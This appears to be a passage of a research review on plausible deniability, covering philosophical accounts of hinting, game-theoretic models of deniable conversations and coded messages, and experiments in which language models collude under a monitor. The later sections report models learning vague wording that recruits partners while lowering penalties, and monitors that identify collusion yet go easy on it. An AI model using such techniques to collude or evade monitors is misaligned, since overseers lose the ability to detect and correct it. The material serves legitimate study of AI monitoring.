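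Peet also describes a man named Yoshiyuki, who hints that a friend is seeing someone by remarking that she has been making lots of trips to town. The remark is easy to disown, but Yoshiyuki is such a nervous liar that his stammering denial would only confirm the hint. If deniability depends on what his denial would achieve, he never had any. Peet thinks he had it but would have used it badly. Dinges and Zakkou can reply that only a competent denial counts, but this answers only the case of Yoshiyuki, not that of the officer who expected the denial.

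The objection about expected denials is convincing for cases like Bassa's. It also matters for AI agents, because a monitor often has to decide on a sanction from the message alone, before the speaker has denied anything. The collusion game works this way, so a vague speaker in it can't be protected by a denial the monitor has already heard.

### Confidence without knowledge

Peet's own solution is that the officer never knew. She was only highly confident, and some responses require more than confidence.

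The model for this is an old legal problem in which a thousand people attend a rodeo but only ten of them bought tickets. Mickaël was there, and nobody has any other information about him. There is a 99% chance he sneaked in, yet most people feel it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. Similarly, the owner of a lottery ticket can be nearly certain it will lose, and sensibly avoid booking an expensive holiday, but does not know it will lose, because some ticket has to win.

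According to Peet, a skillful hint puts the listener in the same position. A few of the drivers who might say what Bassa said are naive enough to think they can pay a speeding fine at the roadside, and the officer knows nothing about Bassa that rules out his being one of them. Her confidence entitles her to warn him or, if she is corrupt, to reply that they can work something out, but not to blame him. The partner and the monitor therefore need different kinds of evidence, as well as different amounts.

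Peet adds in a note that if the officer knew Bassa understood how drivers pay their fines, Bassa would have no plausible deniability. So one fact about an individual can remove protection that a high probability left intact. A confidence threshold does not capture this, because it treats 99% from attendance figures the same as 99% from a witness.

Dinges and Zakkou worry that views like this lead to skepticism. If hearers never know what a deniable remark meant, and much speech is deniable, people learn much less from one another than they suppose. Peet replies that nobody has shown that plausible deniability is that common. Even where it exists, listeners usually still know something less specific. A hiker who hears that the campsite is still "some distance" away may not know that it is miles off, but can know that it is not right in front of him.

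A more serious weakness is that Peet's account depends, as Peet says, on the assumption that blame requires knowledge. Someone who would gladly charge Mickaël for a ticket at 99% probability has no reason to accept that assumption. It also need not apply to a monitor that adds up a suspicion score and punishes everything above a cutoff. Hinting would not protect Bassa from that monitor if the hint's score was high enough.

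### When everyone knows and nobody may say so

Berstler thinks that evidence is sometimes irrelevant, because a social norm can forbid any response that acknowledges what the speaker meant, even when the listener knows exactly what that was.

In her clearest example, everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, and everyone pretends not to know. At a meeting, Mark asks how colleagues could get along better. Alejandro mutters that the office needs "fewer extracurricular activities, not more". A few people snicker, and Mark says nothing. He can't call the joke unprofessional without assuming that the others know of the affair, and the norm of pretending forbids that, so the norm that usually protects Mark now protects Alejandro. If Alejandro had mentioned the affair outright, Mark could have called the accusation ridiculous.

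Berstler describes another practice, two-tracking, in which a group keeps its official exchanges courteous and confines hostility to hints. Colleagues may insult each other indirectly, but they break the rules if they bring such an insult into the official conversation by asking, for example, "Could you explain why you think I'm so myopic?" According to MIT News, she compares this to the Cold War because each side attacks in a limited way and shows the other that it will go no further.

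A rule of silence creates deniability in her sense only if it gives indirect speakers protection that direct speakers lack. The rule of silence in a group meditation doesn't do this, because if someone complains loudly, the others stay quiet whether the complaint is blunt or subtle.

Dinges and Zakkou would explain many of these cases as untouchability, their term for situations where responding is a bad idea for practical reasons. For example, Michael may ignore a colleague's insult because she controls a grant he needs. They don't count this as deniability, since a bribe can create or remove it. In a case modeled on theirs, a politician's staff pay a man $1 million to keep quiet about a drunken confession, and then the press offers him $5 million to talk. It would be odd to say that the politician gained deniability and then lost it.

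Berstler also distinguishes untouchability from deniability, but for a different reason. A powerful person can be untouchable even when speaking plainly, so untouchability does not explain why people choose hints. Berstler explains that choice by norms against acknowledgment. This is a good answer, but her argument starts from hypotheses about what such norms contain, and she offers examples rather than measurements of how often they operate.

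The law gives firmer evidence that rules matter separately from understanding. A witness named Bronston, asked by a lawyer about Swiss bank accounts, answered that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. In 1973 the US Supreme Court held that his answer was not perjury. As Camp explains, the Court reasoned that lawyers are trained to notice an evasive answer and should ask again.

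Outside perjury cases, American courts often look past the literal words. Camp describes anti-abortion activists who published doctors' names and addresses, with the names of the wounded in gray and those of the dead crossed out. Nothing they published stated a threat, but a court held them liable for making one. Courts can also find that two people agreed on a bribe without spelling out the terms, if the circumstances make the exchange clear. The implied meaning was plain enough in Bronston's case too, but it did not count under the perjury rule.

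### How people respond to denials

Dinges and Zakkou, like Peet, tie blame closely to what a hearer knows about the speaker's meaning. Experiments by Bonalumi and colleagues suggest that blame and this knowledge do not always go together. In the study described earlier, readers assigned more blame when the speaker had a motive to mislead, while a denial made no significant difference. A second experiment, with 752 participants, used the same stories but asked what the speaker had meant. Participants chose between the original interpretation and the innocent one the speaker later offered, and could answer "clearly", "probably" or "unclear".

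This time the results were reversed. A denial made participants more likely to accept the innocent interpretation, and the speaker's motive had no significant effect. Learning that the original interpretation was false also shifted their answers, even without a denial.

The finding partly supports Dinges and Zakkou, since denials did change what people believed. It also fits Peet's view if the denial drew attention to an innocent meaning that readers had not considered. It fits less well with the idea that people withhold blame when they are unsure what the speaker meant. But readers were asked how much they would blame the speaker "for misleading you", and someone can mislead a friend through carelessness.

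Bonalumi and colleagues warn that experiments of this kind, including their own, mix up several reactions. A listener may spontaneously reinterpret the remark, may hold the speaker responsible for the false impression it gave, or may consider whether an accusation could be defended in an argument. They illustrate this with a scene from *The Wolf of Wall Street*, in which a stockbroker indirectly offers an FBI agent a bribe. The agent is sure what he meant and openly despises him, but doesn't act on the accusation because, as the broker points out, it would not hold up in court. Asking only whether the broker's denial "worked" would not separate these reactions.

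### Predictions for a machine monitor

A language model acting as a monitor has learned from human writing how people treat hints. It might therefore have picked up their standards of proof, their reluctance to acknowledge what they know, or both, even though it has no court case to lose or office friendships to protect. An experimenter can distinguish the two habits by recording the monitor's interpretation of a message separately from the sanction it imposes.

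If a monitor is lenient because it lacks evidence, it should report real doubt, and it should become stricter as it gets better at reading messages. A more capable model may detect a hint that a weaker one missed, but a monitor that already understands the hint needs more information, such as the speaker's earlier messages, actions or written reasoning.

Peet's account leads to a narrower prediction, which an experimenter could test by telling one monitor that 99% of agents who send a certain sentence go on to collude, and showing another a private note in which this particular agent plans to collude. If both monitors report 99% confidence but only the one with the note punishes heavily, they are treating statistical evidence much as people do in Mickaël's case. If both punish equally, a simple threshold is enough to explain their decisions.

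Dinges and Zakkou's account suggests letting the speaker answer before the monitor decides. If denials protect the speaker, sanctions should decrease after a competent denial. Peet would expect little change if the monitor already assumed that any agent, guilty or innocent, would make one.

If a norm were the cause, the monitor would instead be highly confident but punish lightly, and more information would change little. The remedy would be a new instruction, such as to treat an implied proposal exactly like an explicit one. This should increase the punishment without changing what the monitor believes the message means.

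An instruction can also work by changing how much harm errors do, so the experimenter should test this separately from telling the monitor that hints count as proposals. Telling the monitor that wrongful deductions do little harm lowers k, which should matter most for messages about which it is moderately confident. If it already reports 99% confidence and still barely punishes, lowering k from ten to one should make almost no difference, because 99% is above both thresholds, but telling it that hints count as proposals should make a large difference.

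The weak point in all these tests is that they rely on the monitor's reported confidence. A model that has learned not to accuse anyone without proof might say it is unsure even when its other behavior shows that it understood. One check is to put the same model in the partner's place and see whether it acts on the message. If it readily joins the scheme as a partner but reports doubt as a monitor, it probably understood the hint in both roles and was lenient for some other reason.

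## Conversations that stay deniable when every message is read

The hints described so far protect a speaker because a single message leaves some doubt about what he meant. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) models a conversation without that doubt. Two players with the same goals talk in front of a monitor who understands every message exactly as they do and can object to their decision. The players can often still get the decision they want by talking back and forth and each disclosing only part of what they know, so that the monitor never learns enough to conclude that the decision went against his interest.

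Economists call such conversations cheap talk, because the messages are free to send and bind nobody. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) had already shown that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed. Antic and colleagues added an audience whose interests differ from the speakers'.

### The monitor's starting attitude

The two players must accept or reject a proposal. Each privately knows one relevant fact, so they have to pool their facts, and they take turns as speaker and partner. The monitor knows neither fact but sees every message and the decision. In some situations all three would want to accept the proposal, and in others all three would want to reject it. In the remaining situations, the conflict cases, the players want to accept it and the monitor would rather they didn't.

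The players reject a proposal only when everyone prefers that, so the monitor has no reason to object to a rejection. After an acceptance, he uses the conversation to estimate the probability of a conflict case and objects if it is above 50%, a threshold that Antic and colleagues compare to the "balance of probabilities" standard in American civil cases. He judges only the decision, so the players are not penalized for suspicious wording in itself.

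The players can succeed only if, before anyone speaks, the cases where everyone wants to accept are at least as likely as the conflict cases. The monitor must therefore be willing to go along if he learns only that the players want to accept the proposal, though he need not favor it at the start. If he weren't willing, no conversation could help. His beliefs after the conversations that end in acceptance must average out to the belief he would form from that fact alone, so at least one of those conversations would leave him objecting.

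This condition would be enough for a single expert who knew both facts, because she could announce her decision without explaining it. Two players who each hold half the information have to exchange some of it aloud, and they may reveal too much.

### A mine, two managers and the public

In the paper's opening example, two managers are deciding whether to go ahead with a new mine. One knows only its economic benefit and the other only its environmental cost. The benefit and the cost can each be low, medium or high, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

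| | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low benefit** | mediocre | bad | bad |
| **Medium benefit** | good | mediocre | bad |
| **High benefit** | good | good | mediocre |

The managers want every project that is good or mediocre. The public, the monitor here, want only the good ones, and will accept a project if it has at least an even chance of being good. With no other information they would oppose the mine, since only three of the nine combinations are good. But three of the six combinations that the managers want are good, so the starting condition just holds.

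The obvious plan is for the benefit manager to announce what she knows and let her colleague decide. The public then sees the following.

| Announced benefit | Projects the managers would accept | Chance that an accepted project is good |
|---|---|---|
| Low | one mediocre | 0% |
| Medium | one good, one mediocre | 50% |
| High | two good, one mediocre | 67% |

This plan fails when the benefit is low. If the cost is also low, the managers still want the project, but everyone can see that it is mediocre. When the benefit is high, the public is more confident than it needs to be, but that extra confidence doesn't help a manager who has just announced a low benefit. If the cost manager discloses first, the plan fails in the same way when the cost is high.

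A single vague message doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the benefit manager says only that the benefit is "low or medium", or "low or high". If the cost is medium, her colleague can't tell whether the project is bad and so doesn't know what to decide.

A conversation of up to three turns does work. If the benefit is medium, the benefit manager says so in the first turn. Otherwise, she hands the question to her colleague, and everyone can then infer that the benefit is low or high.

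If the benefit is medium, the cost manager rejects the project when the cost is high and accepts it when the cost is low or medium, without saying which. A low cost would make the project good and a medium cost would make it mediocre, so the public see an even chance of each and don't object.

If the benefit manager has passed, the cost manager accepts the project when the cost is low. The project is then good if the benefit is high and mediocre if the benefit is low. Only the benefit manager knows which, and she says nothing more. If the cost is medium or high, the cost manager reveals only that it isn't low and asks what the benefit manager thinks.

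In the third turn, the benefit manager rejects the project if the benefit is low, because the project must then be bad. If the benefit is high, she accepts it. The cost is equally likely to be medium, which makes the project good, or high, which makes it mediocre, so the public again see an even chance of either.

The managers have now accepted all six projects they wanted and rejected the three bad ones. After each acceptance, the public sees at least a 50% chance that the project is good. Full disclosure failed for projects with a low benefit and a low cost, but here the managers can accept them in the second turn because the public can't distinguish them from projects with a high benefit and a low cost.

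The plan already gives both managers everything they want, so neither gains by departing from it, and they don't have to trust each other's promises. The public would do no better by listening live, because Antic and colleagues show that if the monitor has no reason to object at the end, he has none at any earlier point.

In the model, the public gain one point from each good project that is accepted and lose one from any other. Over the nine combinations, they gain three points from good projects and lose three from mediocre ones, so they are no better off than if the managers had rejected everything. Managers who served the public would have accepted only the good projects, leaving the public three points ahead. The requirement that the public never object limits this loss, because it keeps them from doing worse on average than they would with no projects.

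### Where conversation works and where it doesn't

The same approach works for many larger problems. Suppose two people on a hiring committee each know the quality of a different candidate. Both prefer the same candidate, while the monitor wants the better one. Each candidate's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If one member first announces that the favorite scores 0.25, there is a 75% chance that the rival is better, and the monitor would object if a strongly biased committee then hired the favorite. But if her colleague has already revealed that the rival is in either the bottom quarter or the top quarter, the chances are even, and she can safely give the favorite's exact score.

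Each member therefore begins by saying only whether her candidate is in the middle half of the scale or outside it, and gives an exact figure only after her colleague's answer has made it safe. She must hold back good news as well as bad, because the committee may need it later to offset something unfavorable. Antic and colleagues prove that one such conversation works no matter how biased the committee is, and that only the final decision depends on the bias. They also prove that any conversation with this property needs at least four rounds.

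Some problems have no solution. Suppose that each player's fact is favorable with probability 2/3. The players want to accept if at least one fact is favorable, but the monitor wants them to accept only if both are. Both facts are favorable with probability 4/9, and exactly one is favorable with the same probability, so the starting condition holds and a single expert could accept.

Two players can't always get their way without an objection from the monitor. If the first has a favorable fact and accepts at once, the monitor sees a 67% chance that both facts are favorable, which is more than he needs. But her acceptance uses up cases in which everyone agrees, so conflict cases outnumber agreement cases among those that remain, and the monitor will object to some later acceptance. If she instead says something that keeps him satisfied whatever happens next, the players face the same problem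 as before, with the same odds. Antic and colleagues call this a dead end, and further talk can't get the players out of it. Making favorable facts more common would let them get their way some of the time, but never always.

### When the action gives the message away

The managers' decision is public, and nobody minds that they talked before making it. In other settings, acting on a private message is itself incriminating. Martha Stewart sold all her ImClone shares shortly before bad news about the company became public, and the timing made investigators suspect a tip. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, she explained the sale by falsely claiming an earlier agreement to sell if the price fell below $60.

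*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) uses this case to introduce a stricter requirement, that the recipient must be able to explain her action without mentioning the hidden message. In the paper's model, a receiver such as an investor sees some public news and a public message from a sender. The two share a rule that links the message to the news. The monitor sees the news, the message and the investor's action, but doesn't know the rule. The message is therefore a code rather than a hint, and in that respect the monitor is weaker than the one the two managers faced.

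Cheng and colleagues impose two conditions. The first, secrecy, requires each message to be equally likely whatever the truth is, so an outsider learns nothing from the message alone. As an invented example, suppose the public news is the result of a coin toss. The sender names the side that came up if a company's prospects are good, and the other side if they are poor. He says "heads" half the time in either case, but an investor who knows the rule can compare his message with the toss and learn the company's prospects.

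If she then buys shares, however, she has no innocent explanation, because a coin toss gives her no reason to buy. The other condition, plausible deniability, rules this out. It requires that whatever the investor does after combining the news and the message, someone with tastes she might have would be willing to do after seeing the news alone. The monitor knows only that she would hold her shares without any news and that better prospects make her want to buy more. He doesn't know how cautious she is, so she can explain some actions as a matter of taste. She can't explain trading on a coin toss this way, so the only deniable action after it is to keep holding.

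Most real news is what Cheng and colleagues call directional, meaning that it becomes steadily more likely, or steadily less likely, as prospects improve. Whatever the investor's tastes, discouraging news can justify selling or holding but never buying, and encouraging news can justify only buying or holding. A deniable message can therefore strengthen or soften the response the news suggests, but can't reverse it. News that fits neither pattern, such as an announcement that is most likely when prospects are middling, could justify any action, because investors with different tastes could respond to it in opposite ways.

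### Why the investor learns only a cutoff

A numerical example from Cheng and colleagues shows how little a deniable message can add to directional news. The example has three possible states, which can stand for poor, middling and good prospects. Discouraging news appears with probability 0.6 in the first state, 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The most informative deniable scheme splits these probabilities among three hidden messages, A, B and C.

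| Prospects | Discouraging news | ...with message A | ...with message B | ...with message C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose the three states are equally likely at first. After the discouraging news alone, the investor thinks there is a 60% chance that prospects are poor. Message A makes her certain of it. Message B rules out good prospects and leaves poor and middling equally likely. Message C is as likely in one state as in another, so it returns her to her original beliefs, and she continues to hold.

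No message reveals that prospects are exactly middling, because some investors' decisions would then show what they knew. An investor might lose 10 by buying if prospects were poor, but gain 1 if they were middling and 2 if they were good. With no news, she expects to lose about 2.3 by buying, so she holds. If she learned that prospects were middling, she would buy. But nobody who holds by default would buy after discouraging news alone, so the purchase would show that she knew more.

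To prevent this for every possible investor, each message that accompanies discouraging news must never become more likely as prospects improve. Any such pattern is a sum of steps like the columns for A, B and C, each flat up to a cutoff and zero beyond it. From a single step, the investor learns only that the truth lies at or below the cutoff. Mixing several steps into one message only makes this information less precise. With encouraging news, the steps run the other way, and she learns that the truth lies at or above a cutoff. Secrecy adds another restriction, but Cheng and colleagues prove that, for directional news, the best arrangements satisfying both conditions still have this form.

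They also suggest a benign use. A compliance officer who learns of misconduct from an employee can act without exposing the source if evidence the officer already has would justify the same step. The officer faces the same limits as the investor. If the existing evidence points towards innocence, the officer can't act on the employee's report without revealing that there was one.

### What the theorems assume

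Both results describe ideal reasoners. The managers must know the plan, agree on the odds and make no mistakes. The scheme fails if the benefit manager reveals in the first turn that the benefit is low. The managers must also have identical interests and know it, so neither has to find out whether the other is willing, as the driver at the roadside and the partner in the 2025 collusion game do. Antic and colleagues' theorem is therefore about how agents pool facts, and helps little in explaining how one recruits an accomplice. It would apply more naturally to agents that are already on the same side.

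The theorem also requires the monitor to know how likely it is that a project the managers favor is good. If he wrongly believed that most of these projects were good, the managers could get away with more than the theorem allows, and if he were too suspicious, he would object even to a careful conversation. He also can't set the rules of the discussion, limit its length or force a vote. Antic and colleagues describe this passivity as the only substantive restriction on him.

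People may not manage such conversations in practice. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which greater transparency made committees of career-minded members worse at pooling what they knew when they deliberated. The members had different motives from the two managers, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem, but it suggests that people who know others are watching may share less.

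### Consequences for a monitor

A monitor that scores messages one at a time will misjudge conversations like the managers'. If "The benefit is low" comes first and the managers then accept the project, the message exposes the scheme, but in the third turn it accompanies a rejection that everyone wants. The monitor needs at least the whole exchange, because the message's significance depends on what came before it and on the decision that follows. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model makes good use of a whole transcript.

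Reading the whole exchange may still not be enough. The public in the mining example read and understood every word, but lacked the fact that one manager kept to herself. Asking her for it before the project goes ahead would expose every mediocre project, provided that she answered truthfully or the public could check her answer. For AI agents, the missing fact might be in a tool's output or in the agent's written reasoning. Those sources would matter even more if the agents' private facts were related. Antic and colleagues assume that the private facts are independent, and note that related facts can work like encryption, because each player can then understand things in the other's messages that the monitor can't.

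A stricter threshold would also help the public. If approval required a 60% chance that a project was good, no conversation could get all six projects through, because only half of them are good. The managers would have to give up some of the mediocre ones. But a stricter threshold would also block some good projects when the monitor could not distinguish them from mediocre ones.

A long record is useful against the kind of hidden message that Cheng and colleagues study. They acknowledge that an observer could eventually work out the link between the message and the news if the sender and receiver kept using the same rule, although the pair could make this harder by changing the rule. Knowing more about the receiver should also help. The investor has excuses only because the monitor doesn't know how she would have responded to the news alone. Investigators couldn't go back and show Stewart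 the public information without the alleged tip, but whoever runs an AI agent may be able to give the same model the same task several times with the suspect message removed and see whether it still takes the same action.

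## People and language models in the same collusion game

Ideal reasoners can keep a whole conversation deniable, but ordinary speakers usually have just a remark or two to work with, and only experiments can show how well they do. Both people and language models have now played the 2025 collusion game, in which a speaker tries to recruit a partner to take a third player's money while a monitor may be reading.

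*What happens in vagueness* reports two experiments with people. In the first, the speaker chose from a menu of three messages: an outright proposal to take the money, a proposal to leave it alone, and the remark "Some things are better left unsaid". Speakers chose the vague remark more often when the monitor was watching, and usually recruited their partner with it. In the second experiment, speakers wrote their own messages. They wrote more vaguely when monitored, but still recruited partners effectively.

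Kaushik and colleagues compare their models' results with published results from people. They report that 85% of people made an outright proposal to take when there was no monitor. With a monitor, some but not all speakers moved away from the outright proposal. Human monitors deducted less for the vague remark than for the blunt one.

This design comes close to separating strategy from politeness, since only the monitor's presence changes. But the monitor adds an audience as well as a penalty. Some people may have softened their words because a stranger was reading their plan to take someone's money, and they might have done so even if the stranger couldn't affect their points. A version with an onlooker who has no power to penalize would distinguish the effect of the audience from that of the penalty.

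The second experiment is more convincing because speakers wrote their own messages and had to think of being vague themselves. A menu that includes a vague option gives the idea to people who might never have thought of it.

### Choosing from the menu

Kaushik and colleagues gave the menu to three commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1) and to several smaller models with downloadable weights. With the original vague remark on the menu and no monitor, the three commercial models almost always made the outright proposal to take, so they were even blunter than people. With a monitor, Gemini shifted most strongly towards the vague remark. Claude still made the outright proposal in 76% of trials and GPT-5.1 in 58%. When GPT-5.1 didn't, it tended to choose the harmless message.

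These choices don't match what a hint would have earned. Every model's monitor deducted the full 35 points for an outright proposal. Averaged over all the vague wordings, Claude's monitor deducted 16.3 points, GPT-5.1's 26.1 and Gemini's 28.9. All three deducted somewhat more for the original vague remark. A speaker who takes earns 30 points plus 50 times the partner's acceptance rate, minus the deduction. Gemini's partners accepted the outright proposal every time and the remark 90% of the time, so with a Gemini partner and a Gemini monitor, the proposal earns 45 points and the remark about 46 at most. With Claude in both roles, the proposal also earns 45, but the remark could earn up to about 63.

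Claude had the most to gain from hinting but mostly spoke plainly, while Gemini hinted the most and had almost nothing to gain from it. A speaker in a single round can't tell how much it would gain, because it hasn't yet seen the monitor deduct anything, so it has to rely on a general expectation of how monitors treat vague language. Gemini evidently expected more leniency as a speaker than it gave as a monitor.

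To check that the results didn't depend on one sentence, Kaushik and colleagues wrote 20 other vague messages and ran 30 trials with each. The speakers' results were less consistent in this check. An analysis of the speakers' explanations covers 713 cases in which a monitored speaker chose a vague message and 659 in which an unmonitored speaker did. If both conditions had the same number of trials, the monitor raised the count from 240 to 301 for Gemini and from 197 to 224 for GPT-5.1, but lowered it from 222 to 188 for Claude.

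No speaker chose the original remark when unmonitored, so the 659 cases must come from the other wordings. Some of these wordings are close to friendly invitations, and an unmonitored speaker might pick one as readily as the blunt version. That is one of the results that would count against the prediction that monitoring causes hints, at least for these wordings and for Claude.

The monitor clearly entered into the speakers' reasoning, even where it didn't much change how often a model chose a vague message. With a monitor, 38% to 57% of speakers who chose a vague message, depending on the model, said they did so to limit the monitor's evidence or the deduction. Without a monitor, none gave that reason.

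Hiding the numbers had a larger effect. In another version of the game, Kaushik and colleagues replaced every point value with a description, so that players knew only that taking together was best and taking alone was worst. Under a monitor, each model made the outright proposal in at most 12% of trials. Claude chose the vague remark in 70% and Gemini in 92%, while GPT-5.1 chose the harmless message in 92%. In the ordinary game, more than half of the speakers who hinted under a monitor had worked out that a successful scheme earns 45 points even after the maximum deduction, compared with 40 for passing. Speakers in the ordinary game seem to have kept making outright proposals largely because they could see that the penalty was bearable.

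### What partners take from a hint

A partner who can see the payoffs might take without any message, so high uptake doesn't prove that the hint had an effect. Kaushik and colleagues therefore removed the message in two ways. In one version, the partner learned that the speaker had tried to send a message that hadn't arrived. In the other, the partner saw no mention of a message. The table shows the share of partners who chose to take, with each figure based on 50 trials.

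| What the partner received | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright proposal, monitor present | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Vague remark, monitor present | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Harmless message, monitor present | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| Lost message, monitor present | 40% | 10% | 42% |
| No message, monitor present | 46% | 56% | 40% |
| Vague remark, no monitor | 36% | 100% | 100% |

The vague remark raised uptake by 34 to 60 percentage points over silence, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. The partner needed the remark itself, since knowing only that the speaker had tried to say something made almost no difference to uptake by Claude or GPT-5.1 and lowered it for Gemini. Gemini's partners explained that the speaker would probably fear the penalty, and with the message lost, they had no evidence otherwise.

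In the bottom row, Claude's partners took in 98% of trials after the vague remark when a monitor was present, but in only 36% when there was none. Grice's account suggests why. A speaker who could make the proposal plainly without risk, but doesn't, seems to mean something else. A monitor gives the speaker an obvious reason to avoid plain speech, so the hint becomes easy to read. The other two models showed no such effect. GPT-5.1's partners took every time in either case, and Gemini's took slightly less often with a monitor than without one, so the effect may be peculiar to Claude.

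Without the point values, the vague remark recruited more partners than the outright proposal did under a monitor: 72% against 54% for Claude, 42% against 8% for Gemini, and 100% against 50% for GPT-5.1. Kaushik and colleagues attribute the outright proposal's sharp drop to partners who knew that the speaker might be penalized and couldn't check that the scheme was still worthwhile. That doesn't explain why the vague remark worked better. Perhaps partners thought that a speaker who had taken care to avoid the penalty was more likely to go through with the scheme. Whatever the reason, being vague doesn't reduce cooperation in this version, so the usual trade-off disappears.

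The partners' explanations are consistent with the calculated threshold for taking. In 74% to 83% of cases across all 21 vague messages, partners interpreted the message as a sign that the speaker would take, and when they did, they took 97% to 99% of the time. Claude stated a break-even probability in 46% of its explanations and GPT-5.1 in 79%, and most of those gave the correct figure of 20%. Gemini hardly ever stated one. It tended to argue that a speaker who sends any message under a monitor is already taking a risk, so must be serious.

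### Monitors that suspected collusion and held back

The monitor's instructions were to protect the player whose money was at stake. For each model, Kaushik and colleagues collected 650 explanations that monitors gave for their decisions on vague messages. They had GPT-5.1 mark what each explanation explicitly stated and support every mark with a verbatim quotation, which a program checked against the text.

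| Monitor's response to vague messages | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the message attempted collusion | 81% | 99% | 84% |
| Expressed doubt about the speaker's intent | 56% | 6% | 15% |
| Held back because the message was deniable | 87% | 19% | 42% |
| Deducted the full 35 points | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| Average deduction | 16.3 | 28.9 | 26.1 |

All three monitors usually identified the scheme, so their lighter deductions were mostly not because they misunderstood it. Claude's monitor treated vague wording as a reason to deduct less, much as human monitors did, and its deductions were the closest to theirs. Gemini's monitor usually punished the hints it identified, often with the maximum deduction.

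The monitors' stated reasons also fit the points they deducted. In the 661 cases where monitors deducted all 35 points, they never cited deniability as a reason to hold back. When monitors had identified collusion, they deducted 11 to 15 fewer points on average if they cited deniability than if they didn't.

A monitor can hold back because it lacks proof or because it follows a norm of leniency towards unspoken proposals. Claude's explanations contain some of both. Claude expressed doubt about the speaker's intent in more than half of them, which is consistent with lacking proof. But it cited deniability far more often than doubt, so in at least 31% of cases it held back, citing deniability, without any marked doubt about what the speaker meant. A simple confidence threshold doesn't predict this, though it fits Gemini reasonably well, since Gemini rarely doubted the speaker's intent and usually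 punished.

These percentages show how often a monitor flags collusion, not how often it is right. Several of the 21 messages are little more than small talk about the round. Gemini's monitor flagged 99% of all the messages as collusion, which must include nearly all the small talk. On a real channel, where most small talk is innocent, a monitor like this one would have a high false-positive rate. Every speaker in the game also has a motive and an opportunity to collude, and the monitor has this information. Some of Claude's leniency may be good judgment about messages that contained little evidence of collusion.

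The explanations are also imperfect evidence of why the monitors acted as they did. The answer format put the deduction before the explanation, so a model may have chosen a number and then written a justification for it. Tests that change the monitor's instructions or information would give better evidence about causes than its explanations do.

### Models writing their own messages

When Kaushik and colleagues had the commercial models write a message instead of choosing one, the models seldom hinted without help. Each model wrote 50 messages under a monitor, and a separate model rated them on the seven-point directness scale. Gemini's messages averaged 6.14, and no Gemini speaker that intended to take wrote a message rated 4 or lower. Claude's messages averaged 6.00 and included nine such hints.

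GPT-5.1 had the lowest average directness of the three, at 2.92. However, only 17 of its 50 speakers intended to take, and only one of those wrote a hint. The others had dropped the scheme and written something bland, and uptake fell to 41%. Low directness can therefore reflect either skillful hinting or an abandoned scheme, which makes counts of flagged messages hard to interpret.

In the second human experiment, whose summary mentions no practice rounds, people wrote vaguer messages under a monitor. The models could recognize a useful hint on a menu and often act on one as partners, but they mostly failed to produce one, which lowered their scores. Gemini averaged 44.7 points, almost exactly the 45 that a speaker gets when an outright proposal succeeds and draws the full deduction.

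This changed in the 50-round version, where the speaker saw each result and was told to look for wording that still worked but was punished lightly. Kaushik and colleagues ran this version ten times with each model.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness, single message | 6.00 | 6.14 | 2.92 |
| Directness, rounds 1 to 10 | 2.57 | 2.69 | 1.39 |
| Directness, rounds 41 to 50 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 1.21 |
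| Average points, single message | 46.8 | 44.7 | 41.4 |
| Average points, 50 rounds | 59.2 | 56.8 | 42.0 |

Claude and Gemini each earned about 12 points more per round than with their single messages. In the rounds where they intended to take, less direct wording reduced the deduction faster than it reduced uptake, as the theory requires. GPT-5.1 lost enough cooperation to cancel out the lighter deductions, and it earned barely more than the 40 points for doing nothing.

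Feedback probably explains less of the change than the experiment's term "repeated play" suggests. Claude's directness averaged 2.57 in the first ten rounds, down from 6.00, and fell only about one more point over the other 40. Gemini's scores follow the same pattern. The split is rough because the first ten rounds include some learning, but a large part of the drop may come from telling the speaker to look for wording with a low deduction. Running the 50 rounds with feedback but without that instruction would show how much of the drop feedback causes on its own.

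The most profitable messages scored 2 for Claude and 3 for Gemini, below the 4 that the scale assigns to an indirect suggestion. Partners joined in on messages that the rating model scored as barely suggesting anything. Partners had information about the payoffs and the monitor reading the messages, while the rating model's instructions left out the monitor. As with the vague remark, much of the meaning came from the situation.

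The directness rating also has a weakness, because Kaushik and colleagues told the rating model that a message is more indirect when the sender could deny having meant it. The rating therefore partly measures deniability by definition, which makes it less surprising that monitors deducted less for messages with low directness scores. Within runs, the rank correlation between directness and deduction averaged 0.63 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT-5.1 and 0.38 for Gemini, where 1 is perfect agreement.

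Because the partner kept no memory between rounds, the speaker couldn't gradually establish a private code with it. But the monitor had no memory either, so the speaker had 50 attempts against a monitor that never changed and could have found wording that exploited one of its quirks. A monitor with memory of earlier rounds might have detected this.

Results from the smaller models are mixed. On the menu, most showed the same broad pattern as the commercial models, although the smallest were erratic and often failed to answer in the required format. Over repeated rounds, five of the eight became less direct. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, fell from 7.00 to 4.62. Only three of the eight earned clearly more than they had with a single message. The one that gained most, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, hardly changed its directness, and in the single-message test it had written the same vague sentence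 all 50 times. Becoming less direct and earning more evidently don't always go together. Each small model rated its own messages, so the scores aren't comparable between models.

### What the game leaves out

Kaushik and colleagues assigned the roles, explained the payoffs and told the speaker that the monitor would read its message. Taking the money is a legal move in a game about points, so any reluctance a model has about real wrongdoing may have little effect. The speaker also knew who its partner was. In a separate experiment, models were not given this information, but some still identified a fellow conspirator through ordinary-looking public discussion, and monitors missed many of these exchanges.

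In the menu and the single messages, the speaker knew about the deduction but had no instruction to reduce it, so these tests are better evidence about ordinary agents than the 50 rounds. Under those conditions, the models wrote few hints.

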